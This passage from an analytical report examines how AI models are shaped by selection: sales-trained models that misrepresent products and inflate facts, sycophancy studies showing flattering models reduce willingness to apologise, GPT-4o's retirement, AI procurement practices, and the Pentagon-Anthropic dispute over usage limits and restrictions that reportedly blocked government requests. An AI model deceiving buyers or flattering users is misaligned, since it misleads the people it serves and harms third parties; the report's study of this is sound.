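| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

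El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Even so, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of their contests against the untrained ones.

The rise in dishonesty looks like a correlated response, as when breeders select for short muzzles and get dogs that breathe badly. But the results are less uniform than El and Zou's summary suggests. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. Qwen misrepresented products about 40 per cent more often while selling hardly any more, so the audience's taste may not explain that rise. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the rise comes from the training itself. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent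 gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deception by 5.7 per cent.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). But neither they nor the simulated buyers received the product. A real customer could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone and leave a bad review, and the experiment did not include that pressure.

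### Why people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined flattery in personal advice. The researchers gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

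They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions the model endorsed rated themselves as 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

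These effects have two possible innocent explanations. The alternative was a model that disapproved, so people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. And nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have deserved the model's support. The two experiments with imagined disputes address the second explanation, because they used cases from the forum in which the person was in the wrong, and the effects on people's judgement were larger. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply didn't reduce its influence.

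In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice.

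In another of their studies, 1,364 people used either one of these models or none for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. They also felt more understood by the model as the weeks passed. Three weeks of flattery didn't put people off, which casts some doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction.

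### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that many users found GPT-5 cold, and that their anger forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Only paying subscribers got it. When OpenAI finally retired the model on 13 February 2026, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, many of them against its removal. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

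By then OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A support group had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. The lawsuits are allegations, and GPT-4o was so widely used that it would probably appear in many such cases even if it were no worse than other models. Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it caused others "harm that they really didn't want".

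Users clearly influenced which model survived in the April update, but OpenAI made the selection, and users supplied only some of the evidence it relied on. OpenAI decided whether to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much they should count, and whether to release the result despite its testers' doubts. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a kind answer isn't asking for a more flattering model. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted, respondents valued emotional support much more from friends and family than from AI.

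The August protest was different because these users had talked to GPT-4o for months and asked for it by name, much like owners who would buy the same breed again. It would be condescending to assume that none of them knew what was good for them. Some had heard the warnings and still thought the model helped them, but OpenAI eventually overruled them.

The chatbot's flattery also did some harm to people who had never used it. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in a dispute. Three quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one. The person who gets no apology is in a position a little like the dog's, because somebody else chose the adviser whose advice affects them.

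OpenAI responded to differences in taste by letting people choose between several personalities. That gives users a larger role in selection, but it won't necessarily reduce the harm. If real users chose as the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did, more than half would pick the flattering personality.

### Whether the market rewards good service

AI companies have reasons to serve people well that Boudry's tobacco companies lacked. A company funded by subscriptions gains nothing directly from an extra hour of chat, which uses computing power. It needs people to renew, and many will because the model does useful work. But subscribers may also renew because they enjoy talking to a model that always agrees with them, and it was for paying subscribers that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o.

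Competition has rewarded usefulness in programming. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and describes Anthropic's Claude Code as a leading tool for developers. But someone who asks whether to apologise to a partner can't test the answer the way a programmer can test code. Competition can also work against usefulness, as when Altman asked for better use of user signals while Google was catching up.

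Public ridicule quickly helped expose flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed in April 2025. Reputational pressure was less effective against the milder flattery in the March version, which people didn't ridicule. OpenAI eventually withdrew a model that its staff credited with large increases in daily users, partly because it found the harm hard to contain. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI cares only about engagement, though lawyers for people suing the company say the lawsuits forced the decision.

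Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy and suggest that regulators require an audit of each model's behaviour before release. Their experiments measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later switched to a more honest model, so their evidence doesn't fully support this doubt. An audit would still give users information about a model that they could hardly get themselves. Whether it changed anything would depend on what companies had to do about a bad result.

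## Procurement officers as selectors of AI systems

Many people work with AI that somebody else chose. A procurement officer buys it, with help from IT staff, lawyers and the department that wants it. The choice can also affect people who never use the software, such as a veteran whose benefit claim it analyses.

### How an organisation buys AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves and bought it under the rules they used for pencils and school buses. The table outlines a typical purchase. Hospitals, schools and companies have their own rules, but most of the steps are similar.

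| Step | What counts | Who judges it | Whether the people affected have a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the tool should do | The department that wants it | Its staff may, if managers ask them |
| Bids and price | Cost, the supplier's team, its project plan | A panel of employees | Only if a future user sits on the panel |
| Security and legal review | Data protection, compatibility, liability | IT staff and lawyers | Residents may, in cities with surveillance laws |
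| Bundling | Whether existing software already includes a model | In effect, the software's supplier | No |
| Demonstration or pilot | Ease of use, apparent results | The panel or a trial group | Staff in the trial do |
| Contract | Price, support, who pays for damage | Procurement officers and lawyers | Residents do indirectly, where the city council must approve it |

In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications. They then met to choose three suppliers to give live demonstrations. Suppliers may also offer benchmark scores, which have the same weaknesses as other leaderboard scores.

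IT staff usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. They seldom asked whether the AI gave correct results, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it works as programmed. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing wrong answers with the supplier.

In an invented example, two chatbots each score 12 for the project team and 12 for the project plan. The first scores 14 on price and the second scores 9, so the first wins by 38 points to 33. The second would lose even if it gave half as many wrong answers as the first, because the scorecard has no line for accuracy.

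The cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. Once the AI had started to cause harm, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. Another city was struggling to reach its supplier when it discovered that its contract allowed only five support phone calls.

Many purchases skip most of these steps. Cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a government card because they assume cheap purchases carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for pencils, but a free AI tool can handle confidential information. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' details to its supplier. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools.

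Federal agencies have similar trouble. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them for Congress, and FedScoop reports that it examined 44 AI contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials said they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate proposals and understanding the costs of AI. The agencies didn't regularly collect or share lessons from earlier purchases. Without such records, a buyer can't favour the suppliers that served users best, just as dairy farmers couldn't select for fertility until somebody evaluated bulls for it.

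Cost came up often in the city interviews, but 19 interviews can't show how often it outweighs quality. A study that compared winning and losing bids and tracked how well the winning systems worked would be much better evidence.

### What staff use instead

EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* reports on a survey that 1,960 people answered in autumn 2025. For work, 56 per cent had used AI tools that their institution did not provide. Only 10 per cent said it provided none of the tools they wanted, so many of the 56 per cent must have used outside tools even though their institution provided some they wanted. Seventeen per cent said their own work unit had some authority over AI policy, and 53 per cent said the IT department did.

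Thirteen per cent of the people EDUCAUSE surveyed said their institution measured whether its AI tools were worth the money, but most of them weren't sure how. Zoom, which sells AI tools to universities, sponsored the report, though EDUCAUSE says Zoom had no editorial influence.

Figures for companies vary widely. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions to a language model, while employees at more than 90 per cent regularly used personal AI tools for work. Some of those employees had no official tool, so their use of personal ones was not a rejection of their company's choice. The study was also small, with interviews at 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders.

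In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control (Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). A TrustedTech survey found that 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31 per cent of the employees below them (Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*). If that is right, the people with the most influence over the official tools are also the most likely to avoid them. But both companies sell technology to employers, so they have a reason to make unapproved AI look like a widespread problem.

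These figures show that many employees can get around a poor choice. They don't show how much staff use the tool their employer bought, which would require usage records. They also don't show that the unapproved tools are better, since some people may prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

A government that buys for hundreds of agencies has far more influence over suppliers than a city does. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

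Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office. Under his memo, agencies must get four things from every supplier:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

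Agencies may also ask for the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, the results of tests for political bias, and scores for honesty and accuracy. Their contracts should let them cancel if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. The rules also cover models that agencies buy through resellers or as part of other software. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its own buyers in May.

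The complaints channel gives federal employees a say that most city employees lack, but only after the purchase and only about two kinds of fault. An agency could also use the first principle to reject a model that tells users what they want to hear. But suppliers run many of the tests themselves, so they can present the most favourable results.

The second principle depends on who decides what counts as ideological, and a later administration could see bias in different answers than the current one does. Suppliers have a reason to satisfy the officials in office, so the rule could introduce the political influence it was meant to prevent.

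### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's model, Claude. This account comes mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

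Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said it had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission in real time before making an exception to its limits. Any commander would have good reason to reject such an arrangement. But the district court found that Anthropic could not change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it.

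On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told military contractors to stop all business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority gave weight to restrictions inside Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon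 case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome, and by September had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude, according to Constantin. A presidential memo in June addressed Michael's main worry without excluding any supplier. It barred suppliers from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that the military depends on.

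The two restrictions mattered most to people who had no part in the negotiations, namely Americans the government might watch and people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. The Pentagon can fairly reply that it answers to elected leaders and Anthropic doesn't, but voters can't easily judge uses of AI that the military keeps secret.

### Special versions or everyone's model

Most of the known changes affected special versions of a model or the terms of a contract. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can intervene when they detect a harmful request, while the equivalent in Claude Gov only records a risk score that Anthropic can't see. The concessions Anthropic offered the Pentagon were about permitted uses, so they didn't require changing the Claude that everyone else uses.

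In 2025, the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. The court's account doesn't suggest that other customers got the same change.

The rules on "unbiased" AI also allow special versions, since they apply only to models that agencies buy. A supplier could give a federal agency a model with its own standing instructions and leave the public version unchanged. But if the supplier found one model cheaper to maintain than two, a federal requirement could affect the public version too. There is no good public evidence that this has happened.

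The government may influence suppliers more through the threat of losing business. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and so isn't neutral, but the concern is reasonable. After watching Anthropic lose its military customers, another company may decide not to restrict how the government uses that company's model.

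### What a large buyer can demand

Unlike ordinary users, large buyers can sometimes inspect a model before they sign up and hold its developer accountable for mistakes. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for use. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting before it got clearance for top secret work.

Cities have less power, so some pool their efforts. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, publishes questions for suppliers about a system's training data, testing and performance. Its template contract requires suppliers to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit the system. Some cities also negotiate over who will pay if someone sues the city for bias. A clause that makes the supplier pay creates the kind of liability that, in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis, can keep an expert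 honest when customers can't judge the work.

Johnson and colleagues heard of cases in which staff used the purchasing process to reject a worrying product or negotiate improvements, which is the best argument for having an intermediary. But most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's documents that mattered most to them. The documents also don't help when an employee buys a tool with a card, or when a city takes over a contract another government has already negotiated. Suppliers often didn't volunteer basic information, and employees of smaller cities were often unsure what to ask.

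### Where harm is most likely

Procurement officers judge by proxies, since they compare bids, prices and demonstrations before anyone has used the system for long. They also rank suppliers, but this probably causes less exaggeration than ranking dogs at a show. Many requirements are pass or fail, so a supplier gains little by going far beyond them. A bad purchase can also lose the organisation money, embarrass it or lead to a lawsuit, whereas a show judge risks little.

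Employees can often notice a bad tool and avoid it. Only 11 per cent of EDUCAUSE survey respondents said they had to use AI for work. Someone who must use one particular system all day has less choice.

The people a system makes decisions about have the least protection. A resident can't switch to another city's software, and may not know that AI influenced a decision. An employee may like a tool that saves time but makes mistakes about other people, as an owner may love a dog that can't breathe properly. Procurement comes closest to meeting all four conditions for harm in these cases. These cases are also the least studied, because most of the evidence comes from buyers and employees, and very little from the patients, pupils and residents affected.
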